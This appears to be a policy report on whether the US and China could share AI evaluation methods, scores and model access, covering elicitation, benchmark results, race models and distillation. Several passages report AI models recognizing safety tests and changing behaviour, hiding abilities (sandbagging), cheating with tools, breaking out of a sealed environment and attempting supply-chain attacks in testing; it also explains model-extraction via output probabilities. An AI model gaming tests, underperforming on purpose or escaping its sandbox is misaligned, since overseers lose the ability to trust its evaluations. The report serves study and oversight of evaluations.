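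A shared log format would be a good start. It could list the fields every framework has to record, such as the commit hash, the model version, the limits on each run and whether the agent had internet access. OpenCompass and Inspect could each export logs in this format, so neither country would have to adopt the other's software.

The two countries could also agree on reference tasks, which work like the standard weights that laboratories use to check their scales. Each institute would run the same harmless tasks on the same open-weight model and check whether its score fell within an agreed range. The tasks need not be difficult. The institutes in the 2024 exercise knew that GSM8K was probably too easy to distinguish leading models, but running it still exposed the errors in their set-ups. The two countries would also have to specify how to run the model, because compressing its weights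 to save memory can change its answers.

Finally, an agreement could settle how to report security flaws in the software. If China's vulnerability rules apply to Inspect, a Chinese engineer who found a flaw could report it to UK AISI, which makes the software, but not directly to CAISI. The two governments could agree to send all reports to the maintainers, who would then warn every institute using the software at the same time.

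## Whether sharing elicitation practice makes a rival's models stronger

When evaluators use public software such as Inspect, most of what they keep private is their elicitation practice, such as their best prompts and scaffolds. A rival that learned these techniques could test its own models more thoroughly, but it might also use them to build a better hacking tool.

### Why weak elicitation gives false comfort

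A low score can mean that a model lacks an ability or that the evaluators failed to bring it out. UK AISI's test "The Last Ones" simulates an intrusion that would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no tested model could finish the intrusion with fewer than 30 million tokens. Evaluators who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that no model could finish it.

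UK AISI, working with the security company Irregular, also found that success on its hacking tasks rises by roughly the same amount each time evaluators double the token budget. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If each doubling added the same amount, the model would reach about 17.5% with 10 million. If a government considered a 20% success rate dangerous, the model would pass tests at both 2 million and 10 million tokens, but criminals could exceed 20% by using more tokens.

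Americans might want Chinese evaluators to be good at elicitation mainly because weak elicitation can miss dangerous capabilities. For example, Shanghai AI Laboratory's 30-message limit may have hidden what the same models could do for an attacker willing to send more messages.

### What each kind of elicitation adds

Prompt wording, such as stating a task more clearly or telling the model to plan before it acts, is usually the least sensitive kind of elicitation practice. The step-by-step instruction that Bucknall and colleagues mention began as a prompting trick. Users of GPT-3 discovered it independently several times within about two months of the model's release in 2020, and developers now train many models to reason this way by default.

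A developer can copy a good prompt into a product in minutes, but withholding general prompt wording protects little because a rival could soon find wording that works about as well. Public guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science describes one way to do this, which is to have a language model propose and test new prompts.

Allowing more attempts raises a score without improving any single attempt. A developer can use this in a product only if there is a way to tell which attempt succeeded. Hackers can see whether they got into a system, and programmers can test their code, but a patient who receives ten different diagnoses can't tell which is right.

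In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of attempts and budgets separately. They tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks. Each model had ten runs per task. In each run, it could keep submitting answers until it used up its tokens or began to repeat itself. In half the runs, the model received feedback from the software on whether each answer was right. A run generally counted as a success if any of its answers was right.

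| Benchmark | Gain from a larger token budget | Gain from answers after the first | Gain from ten short runs instead of one long one |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 11.7 points (1 million to 10 million) | 6.4 points | 2.8 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 11.9 points (64,000 to 5 million) | 17.3 points | 18.9 points |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 1.3 points (7.3 million to 10 million) | 10.4 points | 6.3 points |
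| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 0.3 points (16 million to 30 million) | 14.4 points | 2.8 points |

The gains overlap, so they can't be added together, and the FrontierMath figures rest on only 12 problems. Larger token budgets hardly helped on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro because evaluators already use large ones there. Increasing a smaller budget helps considerably. UK AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on both benchmarks by about 25%.

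On Humanity's Last Exam, extra answers added 25.2 points with feedback from the software on which ones were wrong, but only 9.3 without it. Few users could give such feedback on an expert question. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, splitting the budget into ten short runs and counting the best one raised the success rate from 50% to 78%. A product would need a way to pick the best answer, although a small pilot by McFadyen and colleagues suggests that a language model can often pick well on some benchmarks.

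The computing budget is easier to turn into a product, since a developer can charge customers more for longer runs. UK AISI estimated that, with 2.5 million tokens, the strongest models it had tested by mid-2026 had an 80% success rate on hacking tasks that take a human roughly 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, that task length rose to 14 hours. In the earlier work with Irregular, a run capped at 50 million tokens cost UK AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60.

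A larger budget for running a model can also partly make up for weaker training. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much compute at run time to perform as well. A company with millions of users could hardly afford this, but an intelligence agency trying to break into one important network could easily pay $250 for a run instead of $10. However, performance levels off as the budget grows, and models with more training do better at any budget. A rival doesn't need American advice to learn that spending more helps.

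Tools and scaffolds are more sensitive because a scaffold used for testing can also be used in a product. A commercial coding agent, for example, is a model in a scaffold that lets it edit files and run programs. McFadyen and colleagues used a simple, public design in which the model reasons, acts and reads the result. When the record of the model's work grew too long, the software replaced the older part with a summary the model wrote, so that the model could continue. They expect models to score higher with more elaborate scaffolds. Inspect already includes the summary feature, so explaining it to a Chinese institute would reveal nothing new. Sharing an unpublished scaffold that experts have spent months tuning to find software flaws could reveal techniques the institute doesn't have.

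It is often unclear how much of a high score comes from the scaffold and how much from the model. UK AISI and Irregular could not separate the two in their hacking tests. Before deciding whether to share a scaffold, an agency should therefore run the same model in a public scaffold, with the same budget, and see how far the score drops.

Further training for a task is the most sensitive kind of elicitation, because it produces a changed model. It also requires more access to the model than sending it questions does. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) tested it on models deliberately trained to hide abilities unless the user gave a password. Further training brought out the hidden abilities better than any other technique tested, including putting worked examples in the prompt. But training can also teach a model something new. If a score jumps after training on twenty solved tasks, the model probably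 had the ability already. If the jump comes after 20,000, the evaluators may have created the ability, and their training data would help anyone who wanted a model with it.

Transcripts of successful runs can also serve as training data. MIRI warns that developers can spend large budgets generating high-quality examples and then train a better model on them. A thousand transcripts of successful hacks could therefore help a rival much more than the advice that produced them.

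### Whether elicitation is capability research

One argument for withholding elicitation practice is that it closely resembles product development. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which such techniques improved models as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would have. An exchange that gave a rival even part of such a gain would partly undo the effect of American chip controls. UK AISI also wants common elicitation practices across the safety, security and "broader capabilities communities", which suggests that much of the knowledge is useful to all three.

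Advocates of sharing reply that the general techniques are public and that Chinese developers already use them. UK AISI, for example, has published its checklist for elicitation experiments. Companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have a commercial reason to get the best performance from their models, and their engineers learn what works from daily use. Regulators and outside testers have less of this experience, so advocates expect an exchange to improve Chinese testing more than Chinese models.

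This reply is convincing for anything UK AISI or CAISI has already published. It's weaker for methods that an agency developed with help from its own hackers or weapons scientists, because commercial developers may never have found those methods. Officials could use Sheehan's fallback for these methods and discuss only general approaches to testing.

UK AISI describes elicitation as partly a craft and says its methods often work poorly on models or tasks other than those they were developed for. A prompt tuned for an OpenAI model might do little for a DeepSeek model, so sharing it would be less dangerous but also less useful to Chinese testers. Advice on how to search for a good prompt would be more useful to them, and it is already public.

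The two sides disagree most about how much an unpublished method adds to what a competent team could do anyway. Researchers could measure this by having two teams of similar skill test the same open-weight model on the same harmless programming tasks, one with only public guidance and the other with the unpublished method as well. If the teams scored 50% and 52%, withholding the method would protect very little, but scores of 50% and 80% would give officials a strong reason to keep it private. The result might not hold for hacking or biology, so an agency would have to repeat the experiment privately in those fields.

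### General advice and domain-specific recipes

Until someone runs such experiments, the most practical dividing line is between advice that applies to almost any test and instructions for getting a model to do a particular dangerous task.

| Subject | General advice | Domain-specific recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Test at several budgets and report whether the score is still rising | How to divide the budget among the steps of a particular attack |
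| Scaffold | Try more than one, and let the agent keep notes | An agent tuned to find flaws in one type of industrial equipment |
| Prompts | Tune them on tasks that don't count toward the final score | The questions an expert uses to guide a model through a weapons problem |
| Failed runs | Check for crashes, refusals and faulty copies of the model | Where models got stuck in an attack and what got them past it |

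The general advice would prevent many bad tests. The international network suggests starting with two to five tasks and reading what the model does on them before tuning any prompts. It also notes that two companies hosting the same model may run it differently, for example by compressing it or limiting how much text it can read at once. An evaluator who doesn't know this may conclude that the model is weak when the fault lies in the hosted copy.

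When comparing models, evaluators should score answers the same way but don't always have to use the same prompt. If they want to know the most each model can do, a prompt that suits only one model tests the others unfairly. Two institutes could discuss how to choose prompts without describing any dangerous task.

They could also discuss cheating, which makes a model look more capable than it is. CAISI built an AI tool to search its old transcripts for agents that had used their tools to cheat. CAISI has published examples from its own tests, and it advises evaluators to close loopholes in the tasks and state clearly what an agent may do. Describing an agent that looked up a puzzle's solution online is harmless, but a full account of how an agent broke out of its sealed computer through an unknown flaw would reveal the flaw.

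Recipes contain knowledge that general advice leaves out. A biologist who questions a model about a pathogen can recognize a wrong answer and knows what to ask next, so a record of the conversation may contain more dangerous knowledge than the model had on its own. Notes on failed hacking runs can show which step AI still can't complete, much like the threat model for the power grid. In both fields, evaluators could tell a foreign counterpart that expert guidance raised a model's score without describing the guidance. For an unreleased model, even that would reveal something about its ability.

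Some of an agency's testing choices sound general but also reveal which threats it prioritizes. UK AISI uses elicitation to estimate what attackers with different skills and resources could achieve. If an agency put nearly all its effort into testing with expert-built scaffolds and very large budgets, a reader could infer that it worries more about foreign governments than about petty criminals. Evaluators can avoid revealing this by recommending a wide range of budgets and skill levels without saying which they test most.

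### Models that recognize a test

Even good elicitation can give misleading results if a model recognizes that it is being tested. The model may behave better than it would in ordinary use, or deliberately underperform to hide a dangerous ability. In June 2026, the Singapore laboratory Neo Research published results for several Chinese models. It adapted an Anthropic test that puts a model in an invented situation where something threatens its goals or continued operation, and measured how often the model recognized the situation as a test and changed its response.

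Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 did so 60% of the time, Zhipu's GLM 5.1 39% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 17%, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus had the highest rate, at nearly 80%. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that the Chinese models' rates had risen from almost zero within a few months.

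These figures come from a single, well-known kind of test, so some models' training data may have included descriptions of it. They also don't show whether the models would hide an ability to hack. DeepSeek's model wrote in its reasoning that its situation was probably fictional, but it often failed to act on this. Neo Research attributed the model's low rate to weaker reasoning rather than greater honesty.

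A better prompt may not help when a model is deliberately underperforming. Further training worked best in *The Elicitation Game*, but researchers had built the models tested there to hide their abilities, and a model that learned to do so on its own might respond differently. The international network asks evaluators to report when a model says it thinks it is being tested. It warns that a model can also recognize a test without saying so, and researchers don't yet know how to measure this reliably.

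Both countries would gain from sharing the warning signs that a model is holding back during tests. Chinese regulators and American testers both assume that a model will behave the same way after release as it did in testing, and people in each country use models from the other. A Chinese evaluator who learned to spot a model that was holding back could catch a danger before it reached American users, without learning how to make the model more capable.

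The exchange would still carry some risk. If developers train their models to stop showing the warning signs, the models may still recognize tests but leave less evidence. A dishonest developer that wanted its model to behave well only in tests would benefit most from a list of details that give a particular test away, such as odd file names or an implausible company. Each government should keep the list for its own tests private and share the general signs, such as a model that mentions being watched or improves suspiciously fast with a little training.

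How often an unreleased model recognizes tests may also indicate how capable it is, since Neo Research found that the rate rose as Chinese models improved. The two countries could avoid disclosing this by working only with open-weight models, which anyone can already use. An American and a Chinese institute could run the same public test on the same models, mark the transcripts in which a model seemed to recognize the test, and compare their marks. Chinese reviewers would probably notice signs of recognition in Chinese-language reasoning that Americans miss, and Americans might do better in English, so each could correct the other's mistakes.

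## What aggregate evaluation scores reveal to a rival government

How much a rival learns from a test score depends mostly on whether it could have measured the same thing itself. Chinese analysts can buy access to a released American model and run public tests on it, so they learn almost nothing from an ordinary score for that model. They can't run those tests on an unreleased model, or on a released model with its safeguards switched off.

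### The assessment of Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model on July 16, 2026, and the British and American testing bodies published their findings a week later. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests. In ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, into working attacks. "The Last Ones," the simulated network intrusion described earlier, has 32 steps.

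| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 (Chinese) | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% on average |
| Complete attacks on ExploitBench | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones" | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

The assessment's text rounds the Chinese scores to 32% and 24%. The American average appears only in a chart. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* and other news reports took the 76.2% figure from that chart.

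These percentages are easy to misread because ExploitBench gives partial credit. It grades 16 stages of progress, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 could therefore score 32% without completing any attacks. Anyone who read the American models' 76.2% as a success rate would overestimate them, because they completed about 49% of the attacks.

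Averages can also make a model look weaker than it is. Kimi K3 usually stopped about halfway through the simulated network, but it finished the whole intrusion in one of its ten attempts. That one success matters more than the average to an attacker who can try many times.

Beijing learned more from the assessment about American models than about Kimi K3, which Moonshot could test on ExploitBench itself. UK AISI and CAISI had switched off the safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability, which customers can't do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that its later model GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A Chinese institute that tested the public version would learn more about the safeguards than about the model's hacking ability.

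The 44-point gap is probably a little too wide. The evaluators ran only some of their cyber tests on Kimi K3 because of how it was hosted, and they based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a related analysis of other open-weight models, says its setup probably understates their ability slightly because the institute made no special effort to get their best performance.

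### What withholding the names hid

UK AISI and CAISI did not name the American models behind the average. This hid which company was ahead, how many models they averaged and how much the models' scores differed. If there were two models, both might have scored about 76%, or one might have scored 100% and the other 52.4%.

If the models' average score was 76.2%, at least one of them must have scored that high or higher. A government planning its defenses mainly needs to know that such a model exists, and doesn't need the developer's name.

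Analysts could also try to identify the unnamed models. The assessment gives the success rates of the two best publicly released closed-weight models on "The Last Ones" as 6 and 7 out of 10. UK AISI had separately reported 6 out of 10 for a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and 3 out of 10 for GPT-5.5. The Mythos Preview score matches one of the assessment's scores, but Anthropic had held that model back from general release, so the match may be a coincidence.

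UK AISI named American models in its analysis of open-weight models, published at about the same time. It found GLM-5.2 comparable to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex on short hacking tasks. Withholding names in the Kimi K3 assessment may have spared the companies an unwelcome ranking, but it concealed little about American AI as a whole.

Scores in several fields can also suggest how a developer trained its model. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable, or training its own model on the stronger model's outputs. The Decoder argued that the cyber results fit the accusation. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Fable's answers would learn much more about programming than about attacks. However, Moonshot may have just put less effort into hacking skills. Chinese analysts with similar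 sets of scores could speculate about American training methods in the same way.

### Speed, priorities and private tests

A series of scores shows how fast models are improving. UK AISI estimated that the best open-weight models it tested were 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed ones in cyber capability, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, so a reader could have predicted an open-weight equivalent between August and November. Five months after Mythos Preview appeared, the two House chairs compared Zhipu's newest model to it, a claim that fits that prediction. UK AISI cautioned that its results did not show whether open models would repeat the most recent jumps.

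A government's priorities are harder to infer from published scores. CAISI tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, on cyber, software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematics, but the joint assessment of Kimi K3 covered only cyber. A Chinese reader could not tell from this alone whether hacking had become Washington's main concern. The evaluators may have chosen cyber because it was UK AISI's specialty or because they could get results quickly. They may also have tested Kimi K3 on biology and kept the results private.

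Published results can reveal that private tests exist, and sometimes how a model did on them. UK AISI and CAISI disclosed that they had used both public and private benchmarks. Less obviously, an agency can leak a result by publishing an overall score and most of its parts. Suppose the overall score is 60, the simple average of four tests, and the agency publishes three of the results: 65, 70 and 75. The fourth must be 30 (4 × 60 − 210), and a reader who knows what the other three tests measure may be able to guess the fourth test's subject.

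UK AISI has also chosen to publish the difficulty of 70 of the 96 short hacking tasks in its private tests: 18 suit people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit apprentices, 19 suit practitioners and 8 suit experts. Because there are only eight expert tasks, each one changes the score at that level by 12.5 percentage points. A foreign analyst can tell that this part of the test would not pick up small differences between very strong models.

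### The Astra results

In December 2026 the institute published much more about two American models. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes attacks on Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated company network, which has stronger security than "The Last Ones" and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs before an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. UK AISI put GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost at $168. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reported that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

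A rival can use the cost per attempt to estimate how many attempts it could afford, which it couldn't do from the success rate alone. An intelligence agency that had the model without its safeguards could make almost 6,000 attempts for $1 million. But the simulated network had no security team, and a setup error gave the models a head start, so a real intrusion could fail more often and cost more.

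A rival also can't tell from a perfect result how much more the model can do. Zero Energy can't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra barely managed the attack or could have beaten a much harder network. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, gives a better idea of GPT-6 Astra's limits. The model's success rate on attacks against real software and hardware was 63% on easy challenges and 39% on hard ones, up from 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category. That failure may be more useful to a rival than Zero Energy's 12 out of 12, because it indicates which defenses still hold.

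Britain's National Cyber Security Centre used the result in UK AISI's detailed report to warn organizations to reassess their resilience, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Companies could act on the warning because they knew which model was involved, and that it needed neither a planted flaw nor much money. An average score that didn't name the models would not have served this purpose. OpenAI had already released both models, so the report didn't disclose their existence.

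### Scores and findings

A model can also make discoveries during testing, and these need more protection than its scores. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

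If an evaluation uncovers a method for breaking a code, an attacker could use that method but could not break the code with a benchmark score alone. An agreement to exchange "aggregate results" should therefore exclude such discoveries, even in brief summaries.

Even the short announcement gave rivals some clues. The companies said that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and did not affect the US government's new post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Foreign mathematicians can infer that they should look at the older systems those standards will replace, and that the search is worthwhile, since two laboratories succeeded independently. The companies did not explain why they withheld the dates, but a date could have helped a rival work out which generation of models made the discovery and how long the US government had known.

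Revealing so little also caused problems. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), on December 2 the National Security Agency called for faster encryption upgrades, but the same day it and two other government bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Even security experts struggled to judge how serious the problem was, and cryptocurrencies plunged. Beijing had a further worry. The companies had told the US government first, so Chinese officials couldn't rule out that American intelligence was already using the weaknesses.

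### Whether disclosure calms or speeds a race

A country that learns its rival's strength might relax, or it might cut corners to catch up. Two mathematical models of technology races differ on which is more likely.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Enmity, e, measures how much teams hate to lose. At 0 they don't mind who wins, and at 1 they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A larger µ makes skill matter more relative to risk-taking.

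For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Setting | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the big risks, so disaster is likely only if both teams are weak. When both capabilities are public, disaster is most likely when the race is close. The leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, e, up to a maximum of 1. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. Publishing both capabilities makes disaster more likely in the first row of the table and less likely in the second, where enmity is lower and skill matters less.

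Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model, the chance that one country beats another is

1 / (1 + e^(−m × lead))

where e is now the mathematical constant (about 2.718), the lead is the difference between the two countries' scores, and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. With a lead of 0.5, a country wins 62% of the time if m is 1 and 95% of the time if m is 6. As m grows without limit, luck disappears and the model becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues.

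In an example with high enmity, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities was more dangerous than private knowledge only when m, which measures how much capability rather than luck decides the race, was above 6. Below that, publishing capabilities reduced the risk. When luck matters a lot, cutting safety to gain a small lead achieves little, so even close rivals take more care. Countries that discover their capabilities are far apart also compete less.

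In both models, the safest situation is one in which nobody knows even their own capability. This isn't useful advice for governments that evaluate AI models, because they do so to learn their own capability.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their argument with two Cold War cases. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his missile production, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviets were far ahead. The United States built up quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviets' 4. Accurate information might have calmed that race. But in 1957 Sputnik, the first satellite, showed Washington that the Soviets were ahead in a close contest, and the Americans sped up their own program. The researchers chose these cases to fit their model, so they are weak evidence that it is right.

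The Kimi K3 results could have either effect. The 44-point gap looked reassuring, and Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, wrote that it challenged Washington's growing anxiety about Chinese AI. But a lag of 4 to 7 months is short, and it had been shrinking. Whether it would lead either country to neglect safety depends on how decisive a few months are. If the leader could use its AI to speed up its research and pull away, even a small lead would be highly decisive, and close scores would be dangerous. If laggards can always catch up, publishing the scores should do less harm.

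Disclosing scores can also correct a rival's mistaken beliefs. Guest and Williams suspect that governments tend to overestimate their rivals, because security agencies plan for the worst. If so, a true score would usually be lower than the rival feared. As evidence against this view, they mention that ChatGPT's abilities seem to have surprised many governments.

Neither model is a good guide to a single disclosure. Both compare complete knowledge of capabilities with none, whereas a published score removes only part of the uncertainty. Both measure the risk of accidents, not deliberate attacks. In their basic versions, only the winner can cause a disaster, although an AI system from either country could do so. Emery-Xu and colleagues also examined a race in which both sides' precautions matter. If those precautions matter equally, enmity is 0.9 and neither country knows its own or its rival's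 capabilities, each country's safety level can fall to 55% of what it would otherwise be, because each bears the full burden of its own caution but shares the benefit.

### Ways to make a score reveal less

Governments can publish or exchange results in a less revealing form. The table applies four methods to the ExploitBench results.

| Method | What readers would see | What they would lose |
|---|---|---|
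| Broad bands | American average 60–80%, both Chinese models 20–40% | Kimi K3's improvement on GLM-5.2 |
| Pass or fail at 50% | Only the American average is above the line | How close the Chinese models are to the line |
| Six-month delay | The exact scores, in January 2027 | Time to prepare |
| Unnamed models | The scores as published in July | The chance to repeat the test on the American models |

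Reporting scores in bands conceals a single result better than a series of results. If a model moves from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band after a small update, readers can tell that its score is close to 60%. Bands are most useful when they have a practical meaning. A company can learn more about the attackers it may face from UK AISI's four levels of difficulty, which range from technical non-expert to expert, than from a range of percentages.

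A pass-or-fail result reveals the least about a model that is far from the threshold. Near the threshold, the timing of a change in the result is informative. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level for cyber capability. That rating showed foreign governments when a major advance had occurred, but it revealed less about the model's full ability than its 100% score on ExploitBench did, which was also public.

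Publishing AI scores late makes them safer to share because they go out of date quickly. UK AISI did not publish its 2025 estimates of the gap between open and closed models until the following summer, when newer results had replaced them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* contains two years of test results, released together. But UK AISI describes that gap, 4 to 7 months, as the time defenders have to prepare before similar abilities spread to open-weight models. A six-month delay would use up most or all of that time. Old scores are therefore much more useful for comparing test methods with China than for warning of a new danger.

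Readers lose less information when evaluators leave out names but still state how many models they tested and how widely the scores varied. In the Kimi K3 assessment, those details would have made the American average easier to interpret without identifying a company. Beijing would also have learned more about the strongest American model, so an agency that mainly wants to hide its country's best result should publish only the average.

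### Unreleased models

A rival learns the most from scores for unreleased models, because it has no legal way to test those models itself. The scores show what the rival may face in a few months and how far a laboratory's private models are ahead of its products. Suppose a company's public model scores 60 on a test, its unreleased model scores 85, and the best public scores have been rising by 5 points a month. The unreleased model is then about five months ahead of the public one.

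Reporting scores in 20-point bands would make this estimate less precise but would not prevent it. A reader who saw the public model in the 60–80 band and the unreleased one in the 80–100 band could still conclude that the unreleased model was at least slightly better, and possibly considerably better.

A model's name doesn't always show whether a score is safe to share. The newer version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack called "Cooling Tower", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. UK AISI noted that an update to an existing model can significantly change estimates of the best AI capabilities. A rule that allows scores only for released models should therefore specify the version that customers can use and whether its safeguards were on.

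A government might still want to reveal a strong result, for example to deter an attack. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention the American and Soviet hydrogen bomb tests of the early 1950s as demonstrations that could deter rivals. Other countries could detect those explosions, but a score for a secret model is only a claim. Beijing might dismiss a high score as a bluff and a low one as an attempt to make it complacent. The United States would then have given away information without reassuring Beijing.

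Some dangers that evaluators find in unreleased models also threaten the rival country, which can protect itself without knowing the models' scores. Anthropic and OpenAI urged everyone to move to post-quantum cryptography sooner and said they would finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Chinese banks and ministries can follow this advice without seeing either company's test results.

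## How much access to models rival evaluators could give each other

Evaluators need access to a model to check someone else's test results or to look for dangers that nobody has tested for. A developer can offer anything from ordinary customer access to a copy of the weights, but almost every extra permission helps thieves as well as honest testers.

### Seven levels of access

| Access | What an evaluator could find out | What a rival could take away |
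|---|---|---|
| Public service | How the product behaves with its safeguards on | Text to train its own models on |
| Research interface with higher limits | How often rare failures occur; what long runs achieve | Much more of this text |
| Version with fewer refusals | What the model could do for an attacker who got past the safeguards | Working attacks and weapons advice |
| Output probabilities | How close the model came to giving a different answer | Richer training data; some facts about the model's design |
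| Further training | Whether the model hides abilities; how easily training removes its safeguards | Use of a model tuned to the rival's purposes, while access lasts |
| Supervised work on the developer's premises | What happens inside the model as it answers | Knowledge of its design and of how the developer works |
| Weights | Anything the evaluator has the skill and computers to test | The model itself, permanently |

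The order is approximate, because a developer might let visitors inspect a model's internals for an afternoon but never let them train it.

Higher usage limits would help evaluators find rare failures. If a model gives dangerous instructions in one of every 10,000 conversations, an evaluator who runs 1,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of seeing it. A 95% chance requires about 30,000 conversations, which an ordinary customer account may not allow.

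An evaluator who can see a model's output probabilities can estimate how likely it is to comply with a request without waiting for it to do so. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token and then choosing one. If it nearly always begins a refusal with "I" and a helpful answer with "Sure", the evaluator can use the probability of "Sure" to estimate how likely it is to help. The estimate is rough, since a model can start with "Sure" and then refuse.

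Developers can let evaluators train a model further without giving them its weights. The evaluator uploads examples, the developer's computers train a copy of the model, and the evaluator sends questions to that copy. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside testing organizations, recommends allowing this wherever ordinary users can do it. Otherwise attackers could try things that evaluators couldn't.

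The same paper describes a deeper level of access, at which evaluators also see a model's activations (the numbers it calculates internally as it works) and its gradients, which show how changing each weight would change the output. This access has proved the most useful kind for finding harmful behavior and possible sandbagging in open models, but as of January 2026 no outside evaluators had piloted it on a closed model.

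Evaluators also reveal information to the developer, because their requests normally pass through the developer's computers unless the evaluators hold the model's weights. An American company that let a Chinese institute test its model could see which pathogens or kinds of industrial equipment the institute asked about, and so learn something about which threats China prioritizes.

### How access can leak a model

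Distillation needs the least access, since ordinary answers are enough to train another model. Google researchers developed the original technique in 2015 for image and speech recognition, as Toner (2026) told the US Senate Judiciary Committee. In that version, a smaller model learned from a larger one's probabilities as well as its final answers. If the larger model labels a photograph 70% cat, 25% lynx and almost 0% truck, the smaller one can learn that a lynx looks much more like a cat than a truck does, which it couldn't learn from the label "cat" alone. Output probabilities therefore make better training data.

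Reasoning is especially valuable to copy because it shows how the model reached its answer. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes several ways to get it, including collecting questions, answers and reasoning in bulk, and asking the model to criticize and improve a draft chain of reasoning. The brief also discusses using models to grade other models' output, which evaluators routinely do.

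A developer therefore can't easily tell a tester from a distiller by volume. If the international network's July 2025 limits applied to all 40 Cybench puzzles, with ten runs per puzzle and up to 2.5 million tokens per run, the test could use 1 billion tokens. That is not far below the "billions" that US agencies describe in distillation campaigns. But much of the test's total would be text the model rereads, and 40 puzzles offer less variety than millions of different questions. A developer could limit variety by approving a list of tasks in advance, but then it would see the tasks.

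A rival with output probabilities can also work out part of a model's design. Just before a model chooses a token, it summarizes the text in a list of numbers, whose length is called the hidden width. It then multiplies this list by a large fixed table to get a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. If there are 100,000 tokens and the hidden width is 4,096, each output contains 100,000 scores, but they can vary in only 4,096 independent ways. Someone who collects 5,000 full sets of scores and calculates how many are independent will get 4,096. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used this method to find the hidden widths of two small OpenAI models and reconstruct their final layers for less than $20. The width helps a rival estimate a model's size, but it isn't enough to rebuild the model.

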